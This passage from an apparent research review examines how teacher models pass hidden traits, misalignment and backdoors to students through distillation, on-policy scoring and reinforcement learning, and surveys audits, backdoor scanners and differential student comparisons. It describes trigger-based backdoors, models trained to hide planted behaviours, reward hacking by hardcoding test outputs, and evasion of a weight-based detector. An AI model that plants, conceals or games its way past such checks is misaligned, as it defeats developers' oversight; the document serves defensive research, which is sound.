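The result depends on the trait being more consistent than any shared skill. If the four changes along the skill had been 4.1, 4.1, 3.9 and 3.9, the skill's variance would also be 0.01 and the estimate would be $(100,400)$, which again points mostly toward the skill. The theorem behind STIFLE also assumes that students with more of a skill don't systematically have more of the trait, and that changes specific to one task cancel out in the average.

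Even when the calculation works, it doesn't show what the direction means. The result would be identical if the first column measured a habit of giving short answers, which the developer may want to keep. STIFLE always returns a direction, even when the teacher has no unwanted trait. Its researchers therefore describe it as a screening procedure and recommend exaggerating the direction to see how the model's behavior changes.

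They tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B with nine favorite animals and ten tasks, including code, math, news summaries and lists of names, colors and minerals. For each task they measured, they estimated the direction from the other nine students, then changed the remaining student's update $\Delta$ to

$$\Delta-\alpha(\Delta\cdot\hat u)\hat u,$$

where $\hat u$ is the estimated direction. Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the update's component along that direction completely. In every case, some value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 removed the preference while preserving performance on the task. For several tasks, though, performance meant only that the student continued a list in the right format, which is a low bar.

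Larger values of $\alpha$ helped identify the trait. When $\alpha$ was between about 5 and 8, students mentioned the animal when asked for their favorite animal, their least favorite animal or unrelated facts such as the capital of France. A developer could therefore notice the trait without thinking to ask about animals. At higher values, the students' answers became incoherent.

The researchers call this amplification, but the formula reverses the component once $\alpha$ exceeds 1. At $\alpha=6$, the student has five times the original component in the opposite direction. The animal's name still appeared, so a developer may learn from the test what a trait is about but not whether the teacher was for or against it. For a political trait, the developer would need to find out which before deciding what to do. Choosing an $\alpha$ that removes the trait also requires a test for it, so the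 developer can do this only after working out what the trait is.

The conditions were favorable to STIFLE in other ways. The same system prompt gave the teacher its preference in all ten tasks, so the trait was unusually consistent. The students were all rank-8 adapters on a single model. Each adapter has about 20 million weights, but the differences among nine updates can span at most eight directions, so the researchers can't estimate from them how much updates would vary in any other direction. They add a constant to the variance in every direction to make the calculation possible. More tasks would make the estimate more reliable.

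STIFLE could also miss a trait that only some of the datasets pass on. The researchers argue that such a trait is mostly harmless, because a student that acquires it unevenly won't show it reliably. This argument is not very reassuring about backdoors, which they haven't tested, because an attacker who plants one wants the student to behave normally almost all the time.

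## Does reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards avoid the problem?

A developer can also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't train the student to copy anyone. The student writes its own attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The student never trains on a teacher's text, so the pure method can't pass on a teacher's trait. In practice, though, teachers often supply the student's initial training data, the problems or the scores, and any of these can pass on a trait.

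### What does one math problem teach?

Suppose a teacher writes a 200-token solution showing that 17 × 24 = 408, and the student gives each token a probability of one half. The solution then contains 200 bits that the student couldn't predict. Some of them concern multiplication, while others concern whether to open with "First" or "Let's", how to lay out the steps, and whether to call the subject "math" or "maths". Training the student to imitate the solution pulls it toward the teacher on all of them.

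With a verifiable reward, the student might instead write eight attempts, three of which end in 408. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the attempts with each other. As *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) defines it, attempt $i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. The three right attempts score 1.29 and the five wrong ones −0.77. Every token in an attempt gets the same push up or down. The student therefore learns that an answer was wrong but not where it went wrong, a drawback that Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* emphasizes. The eight rewards contain at most eight bits, and the program computes them from the final answers alone.

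The protection comes less from the small size of this signal than from its source. Let $Z$ be the suspect teacher's trait, $\theta_0$ the student's starting weights, $X$ the problems, $C$ the checker with its answer key, and $\theta_N$ the weights after $N$ updates. Each update depends only on these ingredients and on random sampling, so

$$I(Z;\theta_N) \le I(Z;\theta_0,X,C).$$

If the teacher had no influence on the starting weights, the problems or the checker, the right side is zero, and the student can't learn anything about the trait however long it trains. This follows from how the method works, not from an experiment. A developer therefore has to examine all three for the teacher's influence.

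### Starter examples from a teacher

A teacher's traits most often re-enter through the student's starting weights, because reinforcement learning needs a student that sometimes succeeds. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* notes that the training signal vanishes when all attempts at a problem are right or all are wrong. Given eight attempts at a problem it solves 1% of the time, a student will fail all of them about 92% of the time and learn nothing. Developers therefore often fine-tune a weak student on a teacher's solutions before starting reinforcement learning.

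Three published recipes include training on a teacher's outputs. In the Qwen3 technical report, as quoted by Thinking Machines Lab, a model had this training before reinforcement learning raised its score on AIME'24, a set of competition math problems, from 55.0% to 67.6%. Thinking Machines Lab prepared its own student, Qwen3-8B-Base, by training it on QwQ-32B's answers to 400,000 prompts from the OpenThoughts-3 dataset. Olmo 3, as noted earlier, also learned from QwQ-32B. Three recipes are too few to show how common this practice is, but a trait in QwQ-32B could reach students that different organizations trained separately.

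Small models may depend on teachers even more. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) recommend sparse rewards for models that can discover better behavior by themselves, and a teacher's token-by-token supervision for compressing that behavior into smaller models. A developer who follows this advice still trains the small model with a teacher, even if the large model was trained with a checker.

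Would later reinforcement learning remove a trait that came with the starter examples? Suppose the student shows some habit in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, and its average reward is $R_1$ with the habit and $R_0$ without it. In a simple model with one adjustable weight, training moves the log-odds of the habit by an amount proportional to

$$p(1-p)(R_1-R_0).$$

A habit that doesn't affect correctness has $R_1=R_0$, so the reward doesn't select against it. Under this model, a student that learned to favor Britain from its starter examples should still favor Britain after training on a million checked math problems.

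Some evidence suggests that inherited traits survive later training, though it comes from preference training rather than training with a checker. Tang and Yen further trained students of their harm-accepting teacher on pairs of preferred and rejected answers to safety-related prompts. Before this training, the Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm 14.6 percentage points less often than a student of the unmodified teacher. Afterward, both students avoided harm more often, but the gap was still 12.8 points. For Granite-4.1-8B, the gap fell from 16.6 points to 7.0. A math checker would discourage the trait even less, since its rewards have nothing to do with harm.

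### Problems, answer keys and judges

A teacher that writes synthetic problems influences what the student practices, and it often also writes the answer key. For arithmetic this hardly matters, because a calculator can confirm the key. But if a model that denies politically sensitive facts wrote a history quiz and its answers, training would reward the student for denying them too. The developer could avoid this by taking the answers from a source independent of the teacher.

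Many tasks have no answer key, so developers ask another model to judge the student's attempts. In Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, a neutral student wrote five number lists for each prompt, and a judge with a favorite animal picked the best and the worst. Training on these choices moved the student toward the judge's animal when the animal was a cat or a lion, and reversing the labels moved it away. The effect was weakest for pandas. These shifts occurred even though each choice conveys only one bit, compared with hundreds in a teacher's text, so a small signal isn't necessarily safe. The design did make the trait easier to pass on, because the judge ranked the lists by how much its preference raised their probability. An ordinary judge's scores would mix the preference with everything else that affects its ratings.

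*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* used such mixed scores in a standard GRPO setup, in which the reward was the probability that a biased judge gave to the student's list of numbers or invented words. In 17 of 46 usable combinations, students reliably moved toward the animal their judge favored. The effects were small, typically changing the relative odds of two animal names by about 7% between students with different judges. The study detected no transfer from judges of another model family. In another test, a judge that favored harsh answers made a Qwen student describe itself as harsher, but this changed the answers it would choose by less than one percentage point. These results may not carry over to most judges used in practice, which write a rating instead of supplying a probability.

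When the same study trained pairs of students on the average of two judges' scores, the transfer disappeared. This was almost inevitable, because both students then had the same reward, so nothing could make them differ systematically. But it illustrates why a program is safer than a judge. A program that compares an answer with 408 gives the same reward whichever teacher the developer is worried about.

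### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation looks a lot like reinforcement learning, but it brings the teacher fully back. The student writes its own text, and the teacher scores each token. In the usual version, the score for token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

so the student learns to favor the tokens that the teacher finds more likely than it does. If one attempt contains "maths" and another "math", a teacher with British habits will score the first higher, while a checker treats them alike. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves a related point, that moving toward the teacher's choice at one step need not raise the student's chance of passing the check.

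Thinking Machines Lab calls this score "unhackable", meaning that a student can do well on it only by behaving as the teacher would want. That is reassuring only if the teacher has no unwanted traits. Developers can also combine rewards from a teacher and a checker. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes an open training tool that adds a teacher's guidance to GRPO, and *Residual Advantage* (2026) reviews several methods that mix a teacher's solutions or scores into training with a checker. A model trained on "verifiable rewards" may therefore still have learned from a teacher.

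In the bear experiments from *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, described earlier, the student saw the teacher's probability for every possible token. The teacher's preference usually passed to the student even when the two were different models, although a filter had removed any text that mentioned the teacher's animal or related words. The control students learned from a placebo teacher trained on documents without animals. Among small models that differed in starting weights, pretraining data or both, every student moved toward the teacher's animal, and students that shared the teacher's base model did not consistently move further than the others.

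A few hundred samples, which the student reused many times, produced about 90% as much transfer of the preference as 20,000 did. But when a student imitates its teacher, repeating fewer examples weakens the preference, from 34% to 2% in the test by Prasanna and colleagues. Repeating fewer examples may therefore not work as a defense when a teacher scores fresh text.

Animal names probably carried much of this signal. The bear-loving teacher had bear-related words among its ten most likely next tokens over a hundred times as often as the original model did. In a version that used only the ten most likely tokens, excluding 43 animal names from the loss removed most of the transfer, but some remained when the teacher and student shared a base model.

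A teacher can also transmit misalignment by scoring only the tokens the student generates, without revealing the rest of its probabilities. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B students with misaligned teachers on harmless prompts. They used the same prompts and number of training steps for each method, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, averaged over four teachers. The rate was 6.7% for the untrained model and 83.3% for the teachers.

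| What the student learned from | Prompts on many subjects | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Teacher's scores for the student's own text | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Teacher's full probabilities on its own text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On varied prompts, training the student on the teacher's scores instead of the teacher's text made it more misaligned. Changing the prompts to math problems reduced the transfer far more than changing the method did. In a test with another model, Askin and colleagues deleted the student's visibly misaligned attempts, about 15–20% of the total, before each update, and the student became just as misaligned.

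Tang and Yen found weaker trait transfer when teachers only scored students' answers to knowledge questions than when students imitated the teachers' text. With scoring, the students of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers differed in harm avoidance by 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite-4.1-8B. With imitation, the gaps were 27.7 and 23.5 points. The two experiments used different questions, so the comparison is rough.

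Students acquire a trait more slowly when they almost never show it to begin with. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained teachers to end a list one item early about 20% of the time, an error their students made in at most 1 of 808 samples. After 42 steps of the usual token scoring, the students' error rate had risen by less than 0.05 percentage points. When the students instead learned from tokens that the teacher chose at each position in their text, it rose by 13 to 23 points. The factor $p(1-p)$ helps explain the difference, because it makes the push toward a token small when the student rarely writes that token. With five times as many steps, however, 3 of 8 Qwen3 students acquired the error, and Qwen3 students that already made it in as few as 0.11% of samples acquired it within the original 42 steps.

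Backdoors can also pass this way. Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, used a teacher that behaved safely except when a trigger appeared. With a poisoning rate of only 3%, the attack succeeded on the student up to 70% of the time. Limiting the size of the token scores made the student learn the backdoor more slowly.

### Is there a direct comparison with imitation?

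No published experiment appears to compare trait transfer under imitation and under verifiable rewards from the same starting model. Askin and colleagues come closest, but they didn't train any students with a checker. The case for verifiable rewards therefore depends on an argument from the mechanism, which is convincing for training with verifiable rewards alone but provides little evidence about training that uses a teacher in its first stage.

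A more useful experiment would start from that first stage. One copy of a model would train on starter examples from a biased teacher, and a second copy would train on examples from the same teacher without the bias. Both would then practice on the same problems with the same checker, and the researchers would measure whether the difference in bias between them grows, shrinks or stays the same. The starter examples need to transmit the trait well enough to test whether later training blocks it. Prasanna and colleagues found that olympiad math solutions alone passed on too little of an animal preference to study. Tang and Yen's harm-accepting teacher would be a better choice, because its correct technical answers did transmit the trait and many of the questions have official answers that a program can check.

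### Where does a checker stop helping?

Checkers exist mainly for math, code and questions with a known answer. No program can decide whether a story is good or whether advice is wise. The comparison of prompts by Askin and colleagues suggests that imitation also tends to pass on the most traits in these open-ended tasks, and Draganov and colleagues found the same with the Alpaca data. A developer can therefore replace the teacher most easily on tasks where it does the least harm, but may still need one for conversation, tone and politics.

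Rewards can also create unwanted behavior that no teacher had. Suppose a program tests a student's code on three inputs, and the student sometimes writes code that only returns the three expected outputs. These attempts always pass, while honest ones pass 40% of the time. When the student cheats in 1% of attempts, the push toward cheating in the simple model above is $0.01\times0.99\times0.6$, or about 0.006. By the time it cheats in half of them, the push is 0.15, about 25 times as strong. So a rare trick can go unnoticed for much of training and then spread quickly.

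A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may also become misaligned in other ways. Magistrali and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which exploiting rewards in production training led to broader misalignment, and Askin and colleagues add that filtering out the episodes of cheating didn't remove that misalignment. Developers can catch the crudest cheating by keeping some tests out of training and checking whether the student's code also passes them.

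## Can a teacher be checked before its data are used?

For tasks without an automatic checker, a developer usually still needs a teacher, and can examine it before using its data. A sensible order is to identify the model, test it for known biases, run an automated audit, scan it for backdoors and inspect a pilot batch of its data. These checks work fairly well on traits that appear openly in the teacher's behavior, but often miss traits that someone has hidden. They are of little use to a developer who receives only a finished dataset.

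### Which model is it?

The developer needs to know the teacher model's exact version, the pretrained network it came from, and the system prompt it will use to generate the data. In the attack by Draganov and colleagues, the bias came entirely from a system prompt, so an audit of the model alone would not have revealed it.

Knowing a teacher's ancestry helps in choosing the tests, because a fine-tuned model may keep traits already reported in its parent. Several of the later checks also compare the teacher with its base model. But ancestry alone doesn't reveal any traits. A checksum can confirm that a downloaded file is the one the publisher released, but not that the publisher described its origin correctly.

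### Testing for suspected traits

Next, the developer tests the teacher for every trait that seems plausible, such as political favoritism, censorship or blackmail, using the system prompt planned for the real data. If a behavior never appears in 300 independent trials, its rate under those conditions is probably below 1%, since a behavior with a 1% rate would be absent from all 300 only about 5% of the time. Even a low rate in the teacher can be a concern, because Google DeepMind's student models blackmailed more often than their teachers did.

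These tests miss traits that aren't on the list, and they can miss a listed trait that appears only in unusual situations. Brief fine-tuning can help with the second problem. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models on blatant examples of a suspected behavior while updating only a small random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights. They then computed

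$$R = \frac{e_p}{e_1},$$

where $e_p$ is how strongly the model shows the behavior after this training and $e_1$ is the same score after training with all the trainable weights. A few weights are enough to bring out a behavior the model already has, but not to teach it a new one, so a high $R$ suggests that the behavior was already there.

The method worked on two traits that nobody had planted. With 5% of the adapter's weights, $R$ was 0.64 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's habit of claiming to have run code it hadn't run. It was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, which an earlier search had not found in the model. The method also separated Gemma, which has a known tendency to express distress, from Qwen and OLMo models that lack it. In a test with planted behaviors, ten prompting attacks brought out each behavior about equally often in models with and without it, while this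 kind of training distinguished the two groups. The auditor still has to suspect the right behavior or something close to it.

### How often do automated audits succeed?

An automated audit uses another language model to question the teacher and suggest what might be wrong with it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They had trained the models not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses at the planted behavior. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

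The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, without the usual chat format. Tools that read the target's internal activations did worse and often didn't help at all. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behavior. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest.

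These rates overstate how much the audits would help a developer, who wouldn't know which of ten guesses to believe. The benchmark also can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behavior and the auditor always has to guess. Running more audits would produce more wrong guesses as well as more correct ones.

Audits work better when the model isn't hiding anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two benign models. Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their behavior. An accidentally biased teacher is probably more like these models than like those in AuditBench, although its trait may be much milder than sabotage.

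An auditor can also amplify a hidden preference before looking for it. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) took the suspect model's base model and trained a short prefix to make it imitate the suspect on 5,000 ordinary requests. A prefix is a set of learned values that the model processes before every prompt. It is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mostly copies the most consistent one. An auditing agent called Petri then found a hidden preference for owls in 70% of sessions, up from 37%, and one for the soft drink Fanta in 100%, up from 33%. Training the base model with LoRA or full fine-tuning instead didn't make detection reliable. The test conditions made detection easier, because Petri was instructed to look for preferences and the bias came from a prompt, whose effect a prefix can easily reproduce.

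### What can a backdoor scanner find?

An audit can miss a backdoor if none of its prompts contain the trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 sets the backdoor off, a test of 1,000 random prompts will miss it about 90% of the time, so scanners look for evidence other than the triggered behavior.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorize the examples used to train in the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, collects 510 continuations and looks for recurring strings. It then puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and checks whether the model's attention and output change as they would for a trigger.

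*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to check a suspect model without running it. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Some tokens score high in any fine-tuned model, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tunes. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" stood out most.

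In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. The clean model is never trained on the trigger for the hidden behavior, so the two models differ most on prompts that match or resemble the trigger. The method ranks 518 groups of prompts by this difference, and a person then interprets the ranking.

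| Scanner | Size of models | Result on backdoored models | Result on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, backdoors with a fixed response | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Detected 36 of 41 | Flagged 0 of 13 |
| Khilar | About 360 million parameters | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 | Flagged 0 of 6, in a separate test |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | 7 to 9 billion parameters | Ranked relevant prompts above chance in 8 of 8 | No yes-or-no verdict |

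The false-alarm results are encouraging, but few clean models were tested. Zero alarms among 13 clean models is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%, and zero among six with up to about 39%. Microsoft's scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code on cue, but its final step used a score designed for insecure code, so the claim that it needs no knowledge of the behavior is better supported for fixed responses. Khilar found that an attacker who knows the weight-based method can evade it, and cites another weight-based detector whose accuracy fell from perfect on models with 1.5 billion parameters to not far above chance on models with 7 billion.

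Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it is for. Every model has countless harmless conditional behaviors, such as replying in Spanish when told to, and a scanner that looked for all of them would raise constant false alarms. The scanners may have succeeded in tests despite this because the backdoors were unusually crude. Hughes and colleagues built a few hundred similar backdoored models and could easily tell that something was odd about them, but their best method recovered the trigger only 42% of the time, even though they knew the intended behavior. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered triggers based on meaning in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. The detection rates in the table are probably higher than a developer could expect against a careful attacker.

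A backdoor scan also isn't designed to find a trait that the teacher shows all the time, such as a fondness for Britain. Censorship falls between a backdoor and a constant trait because it depends on the topic. Haselhorst and colleagues found a clear signal on politically sensitive Chinese topics in Qwen2.5 and a very weak one in a DeepSeek model. An ordinary backdoor may matter less than a constant trait to a developer who trains only on the teacher's text, because sampled text passes on little of a backdoor unless the prompts contain the trigger. The scan is therefore most worthwhile when strangers supply the prompts.

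### Can a pilot student reveal what the teacher hides?

The last step is to have the teacher write a small part of the dataset under the final settings. Reading this pilot batch can expose formatting problems, common biases and a system prompt that works differently than expected, but it is much less likely to expose a rare behavior. Prasanna and colleagues had a judge look for the planted behaviors in ordinary answers from 14 of the AuditBench models. The behavior appeared in over 80% of answers for flattery, but in only about 0.01% for a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. At those rates, a pilot batch of 1,000 answers would probably contain about 800 examples of the flattery and none of the favoritism.

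Training a student on the batch and then questioning the student may reveal more. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* suggests that a student might come to understand a teacher's problem before the student becomes misaligned enough to lie about it. Prasanna and colleagues tested a version of this idea with 14 teachers, each a fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B with a secret it had learned not to admit. To create the students, they trained the original Llama model on each teacher's answers to Alpaca prompts, including the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position. They then asked teachers and students 50 questions, such as what made them different from other assistants, and sampled four answers to each.

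| Model questioned | Admission rate under direct questioning |
|---|---|
| Teachers | 22% |
| Students from the same Llama-3.3-70B model | 65% |
| Students that shared only the pretrained network | 63% |
| Students from Llama-3.1-8B | 18% |
| Teachers trained to keep secrets by another method | 0.3% |
| Students of those teachers | 7% |

The gap between 22% and 65% is large enough to be useful. Another model, given three random answers but not the secret, identified at least the topic in 78% of attempts with the students and 38% with the teachers. With less pressing system prompts, admission rates rose from 4% to 16% and from 7% to 40%. The student figures are the highest over all checkpoints, which inflates them, but with 200 answers per checkpoint, random noise probably adds only about six points. For some secrets, admissions rose and then fell during training, presumably because the student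 learned the secret faster than it learned to hide it, so a developer should question several checkpoints.

Students of a teacher with no secret rarely made false admissions. For 12 of the 14 behaviors, their highest rate was 1.5% or less. For the other two, emotional bonding and self-promotion, it was 16.5%, mostly because the Llama model already made up such goals under pressure before any training. An admission is therefore a reason to test the teacher for the behavior. Redwood Research expects that this kind of evidence alone wouldn't convince skeptics and that pointing to specific bad examples would be more persuasive.

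The students apparently didn't learn the secrets from visible examples. When students were trained only on text, removing every answer that showed the behavior did not significantly change how often they admitted to it, although they generally admitted to it less often than students trained on probabilities. One teacher's secret was that it grew peppier as a conversation went on. Single answers can't show this, yet its students described it in more than 80% of their answers when asked directly.

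This test may need a lot of compute. The small 8B students, which had a different base model from the teachers, revealed no more than the teachers did. The pilot student should therefore share the teacher's pretrained network, which may make it as large as the teacher. The pilot batch can't be very small either, because fewer distinct examples tend to transmit less. Each student in the experiment trained for 2,000 steps of 16 examples. The teachers with the other kind of secrecy training may have had a stronger tendency to conceal their behavior, or they may have been less aware of it. Prasanna and colleagues favor the second explanation. If they are right, the test would also work poorly on accidental traits that the teacher has but can't describe.

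### What does a clean result mean?

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a teacher has a hidden trait. If an audit finds such traits with probability $s$ and never raises a false alarm, the chance that a teacher with a clean result has one is

$$\frac{0.1(1-s)}{0.1(1-s)+0.9}.$$

This figure is 6.7% at the basic AuditBench auditor's 35.5% success rate, 4.5% with the best tool, and 8.0% at the average success rate for the hardest type of model. Using several different checks would lower it further, but by less than multiplying their miss rates implies, because they may miss the same trait for the same reason.

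A positive result can be far more conclusive than a negative one, but only after the developer has confirmed it. If the basic auditor had a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance that an alarm reflected a real trait would be 44%. Once the developer can reproduce the behavior on fresh prompts, little doubt remains, and an unacceptable trait is enough to reject the teacher. Because every model has some quirks, the developer has to decide beforehand which ones are disqualifying.

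### Teachers reachable only through an interface

Many of the strongest teachers are available only through an interface that returns text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that its scanner doesn't work on such models, and the other two scanners also need the weights or activations. Kane and colleagues suggest that providers could adapt their fine-tuning services to allow limited-parameter tests, which would let outsiders look for suspected traits without seeing the weights.

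Behavioral audits remain possible, and the best AuditBench tools didn't need access to the model's internals. They did need unusual control over the input, such as the ability to write the start of the model's reply or have it continue plain text. A chat interface may not allow this, which would limit the audit to ordinary conversation. Training a pilot student is practical only if the provider also offers fine-tuning for a model with the same base, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4.1 models in the owl experiment. The provider may also update the model without changing its name, so the developer should repeat a short set of tests while the teacher is generating the data.

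## Can comparing students reveal an inherited trait?

A developer who can reach a teacher only through an interface can't inspect its weights, but can train a student on its responses and inspect the student. One student isn't enough, because some of its behavior comes from its base model or from fine-tuning in general. A differential audit therefore compares two students trained from the same base model with the same prompts and settings. One learns from the suspect teacher's responses and the other from a reference teacher's, so any consistent difference between the students must come from the responses. In tests, comparing the students' weights identified simple preferences very reliably, even when nobody had named the trait in advance. Comparing their answers worked less well, and no method has worked well on conditional behaviors.

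### What does the second student add?

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, trained two Qwen2.5-7B students on 7,500 number lists from a teacher with a preference for pandas. When asked for a favorite animal, the students answered "panda" with average probabilities of 53% and 56%. Two students of a neutral teacher averaged about 17%. A developer who audited only one of the neutral teacher's students might have wrongly suspected that it had inherited a preference for pandas, because the model tends to choose them anyway.

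The ideal reference teacher is the suspect teacher without its trait, but developers rarely have one. Google DeepMind's swaps between Gemini's and Olmo's responses use an unrelated reference teacher, which is more practical. The students will then also differ in response length, tone and skill, and most of these differences are harmless. The audit will miss any trait that both teachers have, such as flattering the user, because both students will have it too. Adding a second reference teacher from another developer makes this less likely and helps show which teacher is responsible for a difference. STIFLE instead looks for what several students of one teacher have in common.

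The developer should test both students in the form that people will use, including the system prompt, because Nief and colleagues found that an inherited preference can depend on that prompt. Compression can also change the size of the gap between the students. Developers often store each of a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. In Masud and Shefa's experiment, one common compression method widened the gap between the panda students and their controls from 37 points to 47, and another shrank it to 11. The two methods made rounding errors of nearly the same size, so the developer couldn't have predicted the result from the amount of compression.

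### How many answers does an audit need?

Suppose the reference student shows some behavior in 2% of its answers and the suspect teacher's student in 5%. To tell rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, the developer needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent answers from each student. Setting $z_\alpha=1.96$ allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and $z_\beta=0.84$ gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. The result is about 585 answers per student. With only 100 answers each, the developer would notice the difference about one time in five.

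Testing many behaviors at once produces more false alarms. If the students don't differ at all and the developer tests 300 behaviors, about 15 will look different by chance. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by 300, which raises $z_\alpha$ to about 3.76 and the requirement to about 1,580 answers per student for each behavior. The same answers can be used to test several behaviors if the prompts give each behavior a chance to appear. It takes fewer answers to screen all 300 with the smaller sample, then use fresh answers to retest only the ones that look different. Fewer than one of the 15 false alarms should remain after the second test.

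More answers can't correct for variation in rates between training runs, though. This variation can be so large, as it was for the French backdoor, that two students of the same teacher could easily fail a comparison. The developer therefore needs several students per teacher. If the teachers don't differ, the chance that every student of the suspect teacher scores above every student of the reference teacher is 1 in 6 with two students each, 1 in 20 with three and 1 in 70 with four.

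Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, searched all 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary for unusually likely ones. To set the alarm threshold, Madl trained 30 placebo students without the trait and recorded the largest anomaly in each, so the threshold allowed for the number of tokens searched. About 6.7% of placebo students still set off the alarm, close to the intended 5%. A student with a trait scored higher than a placebo student in 99.9% of pairs. In another run, the trait's own token was among the top five for all 32 students, though this fell to 80% in a larger set of experiments. These students had learned from the teacher's probabilities, with the trait's own token left out of the loss. Students trained on sampled text may show weaker anomalies.

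### Questioning the students

Draganov and colleagues audited students based on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2, all trained on filtered answers from the teacher that favored Ronald Reagan. They asked each student four questions, including what its favorite thing was and who it was loyal to, and had GPT-5 judge whether something was off. They report that GPT-5 flagged all four students in 100% of evaluations, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned Gemma-3 model.

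A developer would usually have learned that a student was odd, but not in what way. The judge mentioned Reagan in 40% of evaluations for GPT-4.1, 30% for Gemma-3 and none for the other two models.

Petri, the auditing agent, barely separated the affected students from the control. On its 10-point scale for behavior that needs attention, the affected students scored between 6.2 and 7.8 with the default instructions, compared with 6.4 for the control. When the researchers told Petri to look for favoritism, the students scored between 4.0 and 6.4, compared with 4.5 for the control. Conditional behaviors were harder to find. For students that expressed love of Catholicism only when Reagan was mentioned, direct questions raised suspicion in 0% to 80% of evaluations, compared with 10% for the control, but never revealed Catholicism or Reagan as the subject.

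Only the Gemma-3 comparison comes close to a differential audit, because all four students were compared with the same Gemma-3 control. The judge was also told that the model under audit was Gemma, so an answer expressing loyalty to OpenAI might have looked suspicious for that reason alone. The Gemma-3 result is still fairly strong. The rates are round numbers, so each probably comes from ten evaluations. If so, a gap as large as 10 of 10 against 3 of 10 would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

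A developer can give two models the same ordinary prompts and have a third model describe how their answers differ, instead of asking about loyalties. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 1,000 real user prompts. A program grouped similar differences, a language model turned each group into a hypothesis, and a judge tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. The developer needs only the models' text and doesn't have to guess the trait in advance.

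The method worked on a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice. One hypothesis, that this model gave unethical or dangerous advice, applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts but picked out the right model every time. The method failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was a woman. Few of the prompts could reveal that assumption, and the method instead reported that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter, less detailed answers.

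Kempf and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with its original, so the differences included side effects of the training as well as the planted behavior. For instance, the financial model's answers averaged 68 tokens instead of 496. A reference student trained on responses of similar length would probably share such side effects, so comparing against it would show fewer irrelevant differences. The comparison still wouldn't reveal a trait that the prompts never bring out.

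### Comparing activations

A trait that doesn't appear in the answers to a set of prompts may still leave a trace in the activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such traces in text that had nothing to do with the training data. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of web text and averaged the difference in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens:

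$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i)-h^{\text{original}}_j(x_i)\big].$$

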